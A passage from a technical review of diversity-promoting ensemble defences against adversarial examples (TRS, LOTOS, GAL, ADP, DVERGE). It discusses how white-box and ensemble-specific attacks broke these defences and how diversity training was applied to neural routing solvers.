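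$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on ordinary inputs, $\bar S$ is the largest cosine between their loss gradients, $B$ is the greatest length of either gradient, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss of either model on the target label. The theorem assumes that both models are $\beta$-smooth, the perturbation's L2 length is at most $\epsilon$, and the denominator is positive. A version for untargeted attacks has the same form.

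The square root is the two-member case of the formula above. For any attack, at least one model's loss rises, to first order, by no more than $\epsilon B\sqrt{(1+\bar S)/2}$. The loss on the target label can fall by at most about $\epsilon B$, and curvature can add up to $\beta\epsilon^2$ in total. The attack can therefore succeed on both models only if one of them already had a fairly high loss on the image. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its average, so it limits how many such images there are.

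A made-up example shows how gradient alignment, gradient length and curvature affect the bound. Let both average losses be 0.1, $\ell_{\min}$ be 4, $\epsilon B$ be 1 and $\beta\epsilon^2$ be 0.5. The bound is 13.3% with fully aligned gradients and 11.2% with orthogonal ones. If the gradients stay aligned but are half as long, the bound is 8%. If higher curvature raises $\beta\epsilon^2$ to 2.5 at the original gradient length, the denominator is negative for both aligned and orthogonal gradients, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

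The assumptions are hard to meet in practice:

- $\bar S$ is the maximum over every possible input and label, so low cosines at the training images are not enough.
- An image of the target class gets a loss near zero on the target label, so $\ell_{\min}$ is close to zero unless the definition excludes such images. In the untargeted version, one confident mistake on an ordinary image has the same effect.
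- The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so no finite $\beta$ covers it. Standard ResNet-20 networks, which Yang and colleagues used in their experiments, are of this type.

Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the transfer probability that rises with the smallest cosine between the gradients, but it is very loose. Even when $F$ and $G$ are identical, so that every attack that fools one fools the other, the formula never guarantees a transfer probability above zero. The theorems are better read as a reason to control both angle and smoothness than as a guarantee for any trained ensemble.

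### Training for both properties

TRS, short for Transferability Reduced Smooth ensemble, adds a two-part penalty for each pair of members:

$$\lambda_a\,\big|CS(\nabla_x J_F, \nabla_x J_G)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le r}\Big(\|\nabla_{\hat x} J_F\|_2 + \|\nabla_{\hat x} J_G\|_2\Big).$$

The first part is the absolute value of the cosine, so unlike GAL it is lowest when the gradients are at right angles. Yang and colleagues argue that opposite gradients would make two members contradict each other instead of merely differing. But negative cosines shrink the shared attack most, so TRS loses some of the protection possible under the linear formula.

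The second part shortens the two gradients at the point near the image where they are longest. The search for that point takes six steps of projected gradient descent within a radius $r$ that grows during training. Yang and colleagues penalise gradient length rather than $\beta$ itself, expecting shorter gradients to limit the size of the weights and smaller weights to make the model smoother. Shorter gradients would also make each member harder to attack on its own, even if all the members were identical.

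The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that three ensembles classified correctly in Yang and colleagues' tests. DVERGE, the strongest earlier method they compared, trains each member on images altered to mislead the others. The transfer attack made 18 attempts on each image and succeeded if any one of them worked. The white-box attack used 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent. The L-infinity limits of 0.01 and 0.02 are about a third and two-thirds of the usual 8/255.

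| Ensemble | Ordinary images | Transfer, 0.01 | White-box, 0.01 | Transfer, 0.02 | White-box, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 88.3 | 74.6 | 7.8 | 58.9 | 0.3 |
| DVERGE | 91.9 | 83.3 | 35.7 | 69.0 | 8.8 |
| TRS | 86.7 | 82.3 | 50.2 | 76.1 | 14.5 |

GAL again did well against transfer attacks, while an ordinary ensemble classified only 10.0% of the images correctly at a perturbation size of 0.01 and 0.1% at 0.02. But the white-box attack reduced the GAL ensemble's accuracy to 7.8% and 0.3% at those sizes, so most of the shared weaknesses remained. TRS withstood the white-box attack best, though it was somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, and its accuracy under attack also fell to 14.5% at a perturbation well below the usual limit. The developers of TRS made these measurements themselves, and other researchers attacked it later.

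Yang and colleagues also trained ensembles with only one of the two penalties, and **nearly all of the white-box robustness came from the smoothness penalty**. Under 50-step projected gradient descent, ensembles trained with the cosine penalty alone had 0.0% accuracy on both MNIST (perturbation limit 0.15) and CIFAR-10 (0.02). The smoothness penalty alone gave 80.7% on MNIST and 13.8% on CIFAR-10, and adding the cosine penalty raised these to 85.1% and 15.1%.

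Even those additions are uncertain. Ten repeats of the CIFAR-10 attack gave a standard deviation of 0.3 points, but every repeat attacked the same trained ensemble, so that figure doesn't include variation between training runs. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues tried eight settings of the penalty weights and the radius. Accuracy under the same attack ranged from 57.4% to 85.1%, and the published result is the highest of the eight. A gain of 4.4 points over the smoothness penalty alone could easily depend on the tuning.

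Where the smoothness penalty acts also matters. A version that kept the cosine penalty but shortened the gradients only at the training image itself had 30.2% accuracy under attack on MNIST at a limit of 0.15. Searching the area around the image raised this to 85.1%, but the search is slow. On one graphics card, a pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 139 seconds with GAL, 350 with DVERGE and 1,292 with TRS. For the 200 passes that Yang and colleagues used, that is about 8 hours with GAL and 72 with TRS.

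Adversarial training was far more effective than TRS at the same task. Yang and colleagues used it to train a three-member ensemble and counted only images that the ensemble had classified correctly before the attack. Under projected gradient descent at a limit of 0.02, the ensemble still classified 76.1% of these images correctly, and adding TRS raised this to 76.6%. On the same basis, TRS alone would score about 17%. Adding TRS helped more at a limit of 0.01, where it raised the score from 88.4% to 90.7%. The largest gain came under a transfer attack on MNIST at a limit of 0.4, twice the limit used in training, where adding TRS raised the score from 8.1% to 98.5%.

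### Smoother members can share more weaknesses

TRS treats smoothness and diversity as complementary, but *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) found that they can work against each other. *LOTOS* is the source of the trade-off that *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* describes.

They define smoothness differently. A model is $L$-Lipschitz if a change of a given length in the input changes the output by at most $L$ times that length. To control $L$, they limit, or "clip", each layer's spectral norm, the greatest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. If every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the other operations do not stretch their inputs, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz.

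Their theoretical argument is brief. Let $R_F$ and $R_G$ be two models' average losses, and let $x'$ be an input altered to attack $F$. If both losses are $L$-Lipschitz, then

$$|R_F(x') - R_G(x')| \;\le\; 2L\epsilon + |R_F(x) - R_G(x)|.$$

As $L$ shrinks, the two models' losses on the altered inputs have to be closer together. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conjecture that the attack is then more likely to transfer, and rely on experiments for support. Similar losses don't guarantee transfer, because a small $L$ also keeps both losses close to where they started, and both models could be resisting the attack. When they clipped three ResNet-18 networks more tightly, each network became harder to fool, but attacks that fooled one were more likely to fool another.

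This does not contradict the theorem in TRS, because the two papers measure different rates. Yang and colleagues bound the share of all images on which an attack fools both models. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues consider only the images on which the attack fools the first model, and measure the share of those that also fool the second. Suppose that before smoothing, an attack on one member of an ensemble fools it on 100 out of 100 images, and 40 of the altered images also fool a second member. After smoothing, the attack fools the first member on only 50 images, and 30 of those fool the second. The chance that a successful attack transfers has risen from 40% to 60%, but the number of images that fool both members has fallen from 40 to 30. Smoothing has therefore helped the ensemble, but less than it has helped the first member.

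LOTOS tries to recover the difference by making corresponding layers of the members respond to different directions. It works as follows for two layers with weight matrices $A$ and $B$:

1. Find the direction $v_A$ that $A$ stretches most and the direction $v_B$ that $B$ stretches most.
2. Feed each direction to the other member's layer.
3. Penalise any output longer than a set limit $m$.

The penalty is

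$$\max(0, \|A v_B\| - m) + \max(0, \|B v_A\| - m).$$

LOTOS acts on layers rather than input gradients, and it does not make the layers fully orthogonal. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues set the limit $m$ to 0.8 in layers clipped to a spectral norm of 1, so a layer may still respond to the direction that the other layer amplifies most with 80% of its own greatest possible strength. Lower limits reduced attack transfer further, but very low ones made the individual members less accurate and less robust.

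The penalty covers only one direction per layer, which is enough to reduce transfer in convolutional networks. For layers with a single input and output channel, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove that weakening the response to the top direction also limits the response to the next few. Their experiments on ordinary multi-channel networks were consistent with this result, since penalising 15 directions instead of one lowered transfer by less than a percentage point. Most of the benefit disappeared when they replaced the top directions with random ones.

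They then attacked whole ensembles with 50-step projected gradient descent, computed on either ordinary or clipped substitutes. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, counting only images that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack.

| ResNet-18 ensembles of three | Without clipping | Clipped | LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other defence | 30.3 | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| With TRS | 30.8 | 35.9 | 41.5 |
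| With adversarial training | 60.1 | 60.9 | 61.7 |

LOTOS gained 6 points over the ordinary ensemble, but clipping alone accounted for 4.9 of them. The remaining 1.1 points are about the size of the variation between runs. The gain over clipping was clearer when the methods were combined with TRS, at 5.6 points, and small again with adversarial training. Adding LOTOS to clipping increased the time per pass through the data only from 75 to 79 seconds.

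TRS alone hardly improved on the ordinary ensemble in this test, and on CIFAR-100 it did worse (12.3% compared with 15.2%). Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did not tune its default settings for the larger network. Their TRS ensemble classified 94.4% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 86.7% in Yang and colleagues' tests, so the penalty may have had less effect here.

The best evidence for diversity comes from varying the number of members. A single clipped ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 26.2%, an ensemble of three had 26.4%, and an ensemble of nine had 27.5%. With LOTOS, robust accuracy rose from 32.2% for three members to 45.1% for nine. Adding members therefore helped much more with the layer penalty than without it, at least under transfer attacks.

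Those results still depended on the attacker's substitute. When the substitutes were ordinary networks, clipped ensembles without batch normalization (layers that rescale a network's internal values) had a robust accuracy of 39.0% and LOTOS ensembles 43.8%. When the substitutes were clipped too, the clipped ensembles fell to between 12.9% and 19.8%, and the LOTOS ensembles to between 18.5% and 27.1%. LOTOS stayed ahead, but an attacker who copied only the clipping removed much of its apparent robustness. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did not train substitutes with LOTOS itself. They ran white-box attacks on individual members, to measure transfer between them, but not on a whole ensemble.

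### Orthogonal weights do not guarantee different functions

Orthogonality between weights can be purely cosmetic. Take two small networks with two inputs and two hidden units. The first sends input 1 to hidden unit 1 and input 2 to hidden unit 2, and the second does the reverse. Their first-layer weight matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

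The entry-by-entry products of the two matrices sum to zero, so the matrices are orthogonal as lists of weights. But if we also swap the second network's output weights, the two networks differ only in the numbering of their hidden units and compute the same function. Their input gradients then have a cosine of 1, and every attack on one works on the other.

In later layers, the directions LOTOS compares are combinations of hidden units, so a network could lower the penalty somewhat just by numbering those units differently. Renumbering cannot lower it in the first layer, because the top direction there is a pattern in the image itself. This may partly explain why Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that penalising the first layer alone reduced transfer about as much as penalising every convolutional layer.

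A more direct approach is to compare what the members compute. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tried both kinds of method on image classifiers. One used projected gradient descent, as a training technique rather than an attack, to make networks learn different features over successive rounds. Networks from later rounds held more information about CIFAR images in their middle layers than those from early rounds. But when Yunis trained a linear classifier on the ensembles' features and tested it on data unlike the original training data, these ensembles did not appear to do better than ordinary ones.

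The other method penalised similarity between the members' internal representations, as measured by CKA, which compares how two networks relate the same examples to one another. It substantially improved the image ensembles in the same kind of test, but in language modelling Yunis found no version of it that outperformed ordinary ensembles. The tests measured how useful the features were on new data, so they don't show whether the more diverse image ensembles were also harder to attack.

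## Did diverse image ensembles withstand attackers who knew the defence?

From 2020 on, several groups attacked diverse ensembles with full access to their weights, some using attacks designed specifically for ensembles. Robust accuracy usually fell close to zero, often at perturbations well below the usual limit. GAL ensembles failed too, although Kariyappa and Qureshi had never claimed that GAL would withstand such attacks.

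### Diversity among the wrong answers

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) was the first diversity defence to get a thorough re-evaluation. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, which came out in the same month as DivTrain. ADP acts on output probabilities instead of gradients. It trains all the members to favour the correct class but disagree about the others.

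Take an image of a dog and an ensemble that chooses among ten classes. ADP drops the dog's probability from each member's output and rescales the other nine to a vector of length 1. If the matrix $M$ has these vectors as its columns, the ensemble's diversity is

$$D = \det(M^\top M),$$

which is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two members, $D$ is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if they spread their remaining probability in the same proportions, and 1 if they give it to entirely different classes. The training loss is

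$$\text{Loss} = \sum_k J_k - \alpha H(\bar p) - \beta \log D.$$

$H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which grows as the ensemble spreads its probability more evenly. Without this term, the training loss would be lowest when each member gave the correct class 100%, which would leave no probability on the wrong classes to diversify. For three members and the settings that Pang and colleagues preferred ($\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$), their equations have a solution in which every member gives the correct class about 59%. Each member gives about 14% to each of three wrong classes, with a different three for each member. Pang and colleagues expected attacks to transfer less between members that favour different wrong classes.

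Unlike Kariyappa and Qureshi, Pang et al. claimed white-box robustness. They attacked ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of projected gradient descent. ADP raised accuracy under attack from 23.4% to 48.4% at a perturbation limit of 0.01, and from 6.6% to 30.4% at 0.02. Training took about 10% longer with ADP, and accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly.

With the entropy term alone, robust accuracy at 0.01 was 43.2%, so rewarding diversity directly added only 5.2 points of the 25-point gain. Pang and colleagues point out that the entropy term also made the members' wrong answers more diverse, because it leaves some probability to spread among those answers.

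### From 48% to zero

Tramèr and colleagues found some of these results odd. Under one attack with a perturbation limit of 0.02, the ADP ensemble was more robust than an adversarially trained one (31.0% compared with 27.8%). Projected gradient descent was also often weaker when it started from a random point than when it started from the original image. They suspected that the attacks had stopped too early. Each of the ten steps was a tenth of the perturbation limit, so an attack that started from the original image could change a pixel by the full limit only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction.

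They used the weights Pang and colleagues released and gradually strengthened the attack, limiting perturbations to 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ten short steps) | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts on each image | 7% |
| A second attack on the images that survived | 5% |
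| Several repeats of the second attack | 0% |

The second attack works in the opposite direction from projected gradient descent, starting from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moving along the boundary between right and wrong answers toward the original. This helped on images where projected gradient descent kept getting stuck. But 38 of the 48 points lost came from taking more and longer steps, which required no insight into ADP.

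Tramèr and colleagues attacked two other ensembles in the same study. In one, by Verma and Swami (2019), each network answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, and the ensemble picks the class whose expected answers are the closest match. Verma and Swami had reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 57% at a perturbation limit of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. A limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same plain grey, so no classifier could be that accurate, and the attack must have been failing. The ensemble used a chain of logarithms and other functions that made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these and attacked the networks' raw scores, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five attempts per class, which reduced it to below 5%.

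The other ensemble, EMPIR (Sen and colleagues, 2020), takes a majority vote of three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. Sen and colleagues had reported 13.5% accuracy under attack at a very large perturbation limit of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent on the average of the three networks' probabilities, which reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5% at a smaller limit of 0.031.

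They sent their results to the developers of all thirteen defences in the study. One group didn't reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

### GAL and DVERGE under white-box attack

None of those three ensembles penalises gradient alignment. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested GAL directly in *DVERGE*, which compares it with ADP and with their own method. (They are a different group from the one that developed TRS, whose first author is also called Yang.)

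DVERGE starts from the idea that networks rely partly on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the image can erase or imitate. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same ones. DVERGE tries to make each member rely on different ones. For members A and B, one round goes as follows:

1. Pick two training images at random, say a cat and a truck.
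2. Alter the cat slightly until one of A's hidden layers responds to it much as it responds to the truck. A person still sees a cat, but A will tend to classify it as a truck.
3. Train B to classify the altered image as a cat.

The members then swap roles. B learns not to rely on the patterns that misled A, but it can still rely on other fragile patterns. Adversarial training would instead use images that mislead B itself, which pushes B to stop relying on any fragile patterns. Yang, Zhang and colleagues therefore expected DVERGE to reduce accuracy on ordinary images less than adversarial training would. Training three ResNet-20 networks took 10.5 hours with DVERGE, 7.5 with GAL, 2.0 with ADP and 1.0 with no defence.

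They tested every ensemble on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The white-box attack ran 50 steps of projected gradient descent from each of five random starts. For the transfer attack, they computed 30 altered versions of each image on other ensembles and counted the image as correct only if the target classified all 30 correctly. They first used ordinary ensembles to compute these versions, then ensembles trained with the target's own defence. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

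| Ensemble | Ordinary images | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 | Transfer from ordinary substitutes, 0.03 | Transfer from matching substitutes, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 3 members | 93.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADP, 3 members | 92.8 | 9.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GAL, 3 members | 88.3 | 9.3 | 0 | 39.8 | 13.8 |
| GAL, 8 members | 92.4 | 38.8 | 0.9 | 21.7 | 5.4 |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 91.3 | 37.4 | 2.2 | 51.0 | 23.8 |
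| DVERGE, 8 members | 91.1 | 56.5 | 10.7 | 65.0 | 32.0 |

With perturbations of up to 0.03, close to the usual limit, the white-box attack fooled the three-member GAL ensemble on every image. An adversarially trained ensemble of the same size still classified 48.2% correctly, though its accuracy on ordinary images was lower (77.2%). At 0.01, the GAL ensemble classified 9.3% correctly, close to the 7.8% that *TRS* reports. Both groups were promoting rival methods, but they trained and attacked GAL separately and got nearly the same result. Even the 9.3% is probably too high, because ADP also scored 9.3% under this attack, and Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced a similar ADP ensemble's accuracy to zero at the same limit.

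Yang, Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a perturbation computed on one member fooled another at 0.03. In the GAL ensemble, more than 80% of attacks transferred between two of the three members, which the penalty is supposed to prevent. GAL gives the most aligned pair only a little more weight than the others, so that pair may have stayed aligned while the total penalty fell. Or the pair may have had a low cosine at the training images but still shared weaknesses a short distance away. Yang, Zhang and colleagues didn't report the cosines, so either explanation is possible.

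DVERGE did much better on this measure, with only 3–6% of successful attacks transferring from one member to another. Yet the white-box attack on the whole ensemble, at the same limit, left only 2.2% of images correctly classified. Both results can hold because the transfer figure uses perturbations designed to fool one member, which fool another only by accident. A white-box attacker looks for a perturbation that works on the members' combined output, and found one for almost every image. Low transfer between members is therefore weak evidence of worst-case robustness.

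In two cases, robustness to transfer attacks and robustness to white-box attacks moved in opposite directions. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues allowed larger alterations in training a five-member DVERGE ensemble (0.07 instead of 0.05), its accuracy under transfer attack at 0.03 rose from 57.2% to 66.5%, but its white-box accuracy at 0.01 fell from 48.9% to 42.3%. They suspected the fall was related to attacks that transferred more easily between some pairs of members. In one such pair, 79% of attacks on one member also fooled the other.

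Adding members to a GAL ensemble had the reverse effect. Going from three members to eight raised accuracy under white-box attack at 0.01 from 9.3% to 38.8%, but lowered accuracy under transfer attack from 39.8% to 21.7%. One reason to expect the white-box gain is that more members with gradients at right angles are harder to fool with one small step. But some of the gain may come from attacks being less reliable on larger ensembles.

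### Why ordinary attacks overrate ensembles

Yang, Zhang and colleagues noticed a warning sign of gradient masking in their own results. At 0.02, the eight-member ADP ensemble kept 4.9% accuracy under white-box attack but only 0.4% under transfer attack.

An ordinary attack can work poorly against an ensemble even when each member's gradient is usable. Projected gradient descent normally follows the gradient of the members' average loss or average output, and the members may contribute to it very unequally. Suppose three members have gradients at right angles with lengths 10, 1 and 1. A step along their sum has 99% of the effect that a step of that size could have on the first member, but only 10% on each of the others. If the attacker first scales the gradients to equal length, the figure is 58% for every member. Fooling the first member is usually not enough to fool an ensemble that votes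 or averages probabilities, so the scaled step is better.

*TREND* (2020) shows this happening in trained networks. In one ensemble, the averaged gradient looked almost the same as a single member's. Averaging the gradients' directions instead gave the members more equal influence, and the attack succeeded up to 1.56 times as often with no more computation.

Averaging probabilities causes another imbalance. Suppose there are two classes. Let $p_i$ be the probability that member $i$ gives the correct one, and $m_i$ the lead of the correct class in that member's logits. The gradient of the ensemble's average probability is

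$$\nabla_x \bar p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla_x m_i.$$

The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for an undecided member with $p_i = 0.5$ and about 0.001 for a confident one with $p_i = 0.999$. If the gradients of the $m_i$ have similar lengths, the undecided member has about 250 times as much influence on the direction of the attack. The early steps therefore go almost entirely toward fooling a member that was already nearly fooled, and the confident members, which the attacker also has to change, have little influence. If all the members are extremely confident, the gradient can round to zero, a problem Croce and Hein fixed by dividing a model's logits by a constant.

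Members' gradients can also cancel out. For example, three gradients of equal length sum to zero when every pair has a cosine of −0.5. An attack on the average loss then has no direction to follow, but the ensemble may still be easy to fool. If the attacker ignores the third member and follows the sum of the other two gradients, each of those two members' losses rises half as fast as it would under an attack on that member alone. The third member's loss falls, but it is outvoted two to one. Training with a gradient-alignment penalty makes this cancellation more likely than in an ordinary ensemble, because the penalty pushes the gradients toward such an arrangement.

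A majority vote has no gradient, so the attacker has to pick a smooth substitute for it. One substitute is the average of the members' probabilities for the correct class, but this can fall a long way without changing the result of the vote, for example if the attack pushes one of three members from 90% to 1% and leaves the other two alone. The average was good enough against EMPIR, but it may not be against other ensembles.

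Some ensembles choose one member at random to answer each input. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) shows that projected gradient descent overestimates the robustness of these ensembles as well, and presents an attack designed for them. GAL and TRS were not developed for random selection, but either could be used to train the members of such an ensemble, and projected gradient descent might then overestimate its robustness too.

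### Attacks designed for ensembles

*MORA* (2022) bases an attack on this diagnosis. It reweights the members' gradients as the attack proceeds, rather than adding them with equal weight, so the search can concentrate on the members that matter for changing the ensemble's answer. The tests covered ensembles trained with GAL, ADP, DVERGE and TRS. At a limit of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, most of the ensemble defences had a robust accuracy "near or exactly 0%".

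This changed little for GAL, which had already fallen to 0.3% at 0.02 under ordinary projected gradient descent, but it matters more for the methods that had looked better. In their developers' tests with three members, DVERGE had kept 10.2% accuracy at that limit and TRS 14.5%. Both groups had taken care over the length of their attacks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried up to 1,000 steps and found that accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points. But a check like this only establishes that an attack has stopped improving, not whether a different attack would do better. Different attacks had already done better against ADP, where more steps had no effect after 250, but repeated attempts and a second kind of attack removed the remaining 10 points.

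The later "Ensemble everything everywhere" classifier used no alignment penalty. An attack by Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

ADP's claim of white-box robustness did not hold up under re-evaluation, and the first measurements of white-box accuracy for DVERGE and TRS were probably too high. These results don't prove that diversity is useless. Tramèr and colleagues leave open the possibility that some versions of the defences they broke could improve robustness.

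### What protection against transfer attacks is worth

Kariyappa and Qureshi can fairly reply that their claim is about transfer attacks, so a white-box attack doesn't refute it. Many real systems keep their weights private, a point Yang, Zhang and colleagues also make to defend their own focus on transfer attacks.

Within those limits, GAL made ensembles more robust. At a perturbation size of 0.03, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' transfer attacks fooled an ordinary ensemble on every image, while the three-member GAL ensemble classified 39.8% correctly. At 0.01, the GAL ensemble did as well as an adversarially trained one (76.6% and 76.3%) and was 11 points more accurate on unperturbed images. This is a real advantage for a system that faces only small perturbations from attackers using ordinary substitute models.

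A defender can't easily be sure of facing only such attackers, though, because the method is public and anyone can train a GAL ensemble to use as the substitute. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues did this, accuracy at 0.03 fell from 39.8% to 13.8% for three members and from 21.7% to 5.4% for eight. The attacker never saw the target's weights and only had to know, or guess, which defence it used. Training a three-member GAL substitute took 7.5 hours on one graphics card, only 6.5 hours more than an ordinary ensemble.

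A matching substitute isn't always the best one for the attacker. ADP's accuracy at 0.02 was 6.5% with matching substitutes but only 0.6% with ordinary ones. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) proposes that black-box attacks should not work against ADP if it really reduces transfer between networks, and ADP fails this test. An attacker can also use both kinds of substitute and keep whichever perturbation works on each image, which is how Athalye and colleagues recommend measuring robustness. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did this within each group of substitutes but did not pool the two groups, so their results show only that the combined accuracy would be no higher than the lower of the two figures.

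Attackers who can submit images to the target may not need a substitute at all. If the system returns probabilities, an attacker can estimate the slope of its loss along any direction $u$ from two queries:

$$u \cdot \nabla_x J \approx \frac{J(x+hu) - J(x-hu)}{2h},$$

where $h$ is a small distance. Estimating the full gradient of a CIFAR-10 image this way takes 6,144 queries, two for each of the 3,072 values. Practical attacks need far fewer, because they don't estimate every value separately. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. Other attacks need only the predicted class. In all of these the information comes from the target itself, so it doesn't matter how much the target's gradients differ from a substitute's. Tramèr and colleagues add that attacks based on queries can even outperform gradient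 attacks when a defence's loss is hard to differentiate.

Kariyappa and Qureshi ran no query attacks, and neither did Yang, Zhang and colleagues. Limiting queries would make such attacks harder, but that protection would not come from diversity. Attackers can also use a model's answers to work out its architecture or train a close copy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that DVERGE relies on adversarial training to resist white-box attacks and on conventional computer security to keep the system intact.

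## What did the penalty add when it was moved to routing solvers?

Diverse ensembles suit route planning because an ensemble that keeps the shortest of its members' routes fails only if every member does badly. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried DivTrain on such ensembles as a comparison for their own method in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*. DivTrain made almost no difference to the results, although the test had little chance of detecting a benefit.

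### Routes, and a network that builds them

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest round trip that visits every location on a list once. The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a depot, a demand at each customer and a limit on how much each vehicle can carry. Each vehicle leaves the depot, serves some of the customers and returns, and the aim is to minimise the total distance. An instance is a particular set of locations, with customer demands in the CVRP. A TSP instance with 100 locations has about $5 \times 10^{155}$ possible round trips, so a solver can't try them all.

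Classical programs find very good routes for instances of this size, but they can be slow. A neural solver is a network trained to produce a good route quickly. Zhou and colleagues built their ensembles from POMO, which Kwon, Choo and colleagues (2020), in *POMO*, designed to construct a route one location (or "node") at a time. At each step the network gives a probability to every location it could visit next, based on the instance and the route so far. The probability of a whole route is the product of these choices:

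$$p_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=2}^{M} p_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the instance, $\tau$ the route, $a_t$ the $t$-th stop, $M$ the number of stops and $\theta$ the network's weights.

The product starts at the second stop because POMO doesn't let the network choose the first. A round trip can start at any stop, but earlier solvers learned to favor certain starting points, and that choice influenced the rest of the route. POMO instead builds one route from each of many starting nodes. During training, it compares each route's length with the group's average, then makes the shorter routes more probable and the longer ones less probable. If three routes have lengths of 10, 11 and 12, the average is 11, so the first becomes more probable and the third less probable. Training requires a way to measure route length but no examples of correct routes.

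To solve a new instance, POMO builds a route from every starting node, always taking the most probable next stop, and keeps the shortest route. It can also flip and rotate the map to get eight equivalent versions of the instance, which gives 800 candidate routes for 100 locations. With this procedure, Kwon and colleagues' routes on random 100-node TSP instances averaged 0.14% longer than the shortest possible. *Cluster-Aware Attention-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pickup and Delivery Problems* (2026) still uses POMO to train a new solver.

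### An attack with no label to preserve

An attack on an image classifier relies on the correct label staying the same, as when a slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog. In routing, however, moving the locations on the map may change the best route.

Route length alone therefore can't measure the damage. Suppose a solver finds a route of length 10.3 where the best is 10.0. After someone moves a few locations, the solver's route has length 12.0 and the best is 11.8. The route is longer, but the solver did better, since it is now only 1.7% above the best instead of 3%. Researchers use this percentage, the optimality gap:

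$$\text{gap} = \frac{c(\tau) - c(\tau^*)}{c(\tau^*)} \times 100\%,$$

where $c$ is the length of a route and $\tau^*$ is the best route known for that same instance. After an attack, the best route has to be computed again.

Routing also has no obvious limit on the size of a perturbation. For images, a small limit stands in for the requirement that a person shouldn't notice the change. But any arrangement of locations is a legitimate routing problem, and a delivery company needs a good route whether or not the arrangement resembles another. Zhou and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that changes be imperceptible. An attack on a routing solver is then a search for hard instances, and robustness to it has much in common with performing well on unfamiliar maps.

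Other researchers have kept some control over the optimum when altering instances. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Geisler and colleagues insert extra nodes into TSP instances to push the solver's route away from the optimal one. Lu and colleagues' ROCO modifies the graph in ways that guarantee the best possible cost does not get worse, so any rise in a solver's cost after such a change must be due to the solver.

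### What the members' gradients mean on a map

Two of the main image defences don't carry over to routing. Adaptive diversity promoting excludes the correct class and compares the members' probabilities for the wrong ones, but a routing problem has no single correct class, and several quite different routes may be equally good. DVERGE trains one member to keep the original label on an image altered to mislead another, which requires that the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged.

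DivTrain requires much less. It only needs each member to have a loss that can be differentiated with respect to the input. Zhou and colleagues use a reinforcement loss:

$$\ell(x;\theta) = \frac{c(\tau)}{b(x)}\,\log p_\theta(\tau \mid x),$$

where $\tau$ is a route sampled from the solver and $b(x)$ is the average length of its sampled routes. Take an instance with just two possible routes, of lengths 9 and 11, that the solver chooses equally often. Their weights are 0.9 and 1.1. An attacker who raises the loss is trying to make both routes more probable, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so the longer route gains at the shorter one's expense.

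The attacker follows the gradient of this loss with respect to the coordinates:

$$x' = \Pi\big(x + \alpha\,\nabla_x \ell(x;\theta)\big).$$

The gradient gives the direction and strength of the move for each location. The projection $\Pi$ then rescales the coordinates so that they fit the map again. Unlike the usual image attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient, this attack also uses its magnitude, so it moves the locations less when a solver's loss is flatter.

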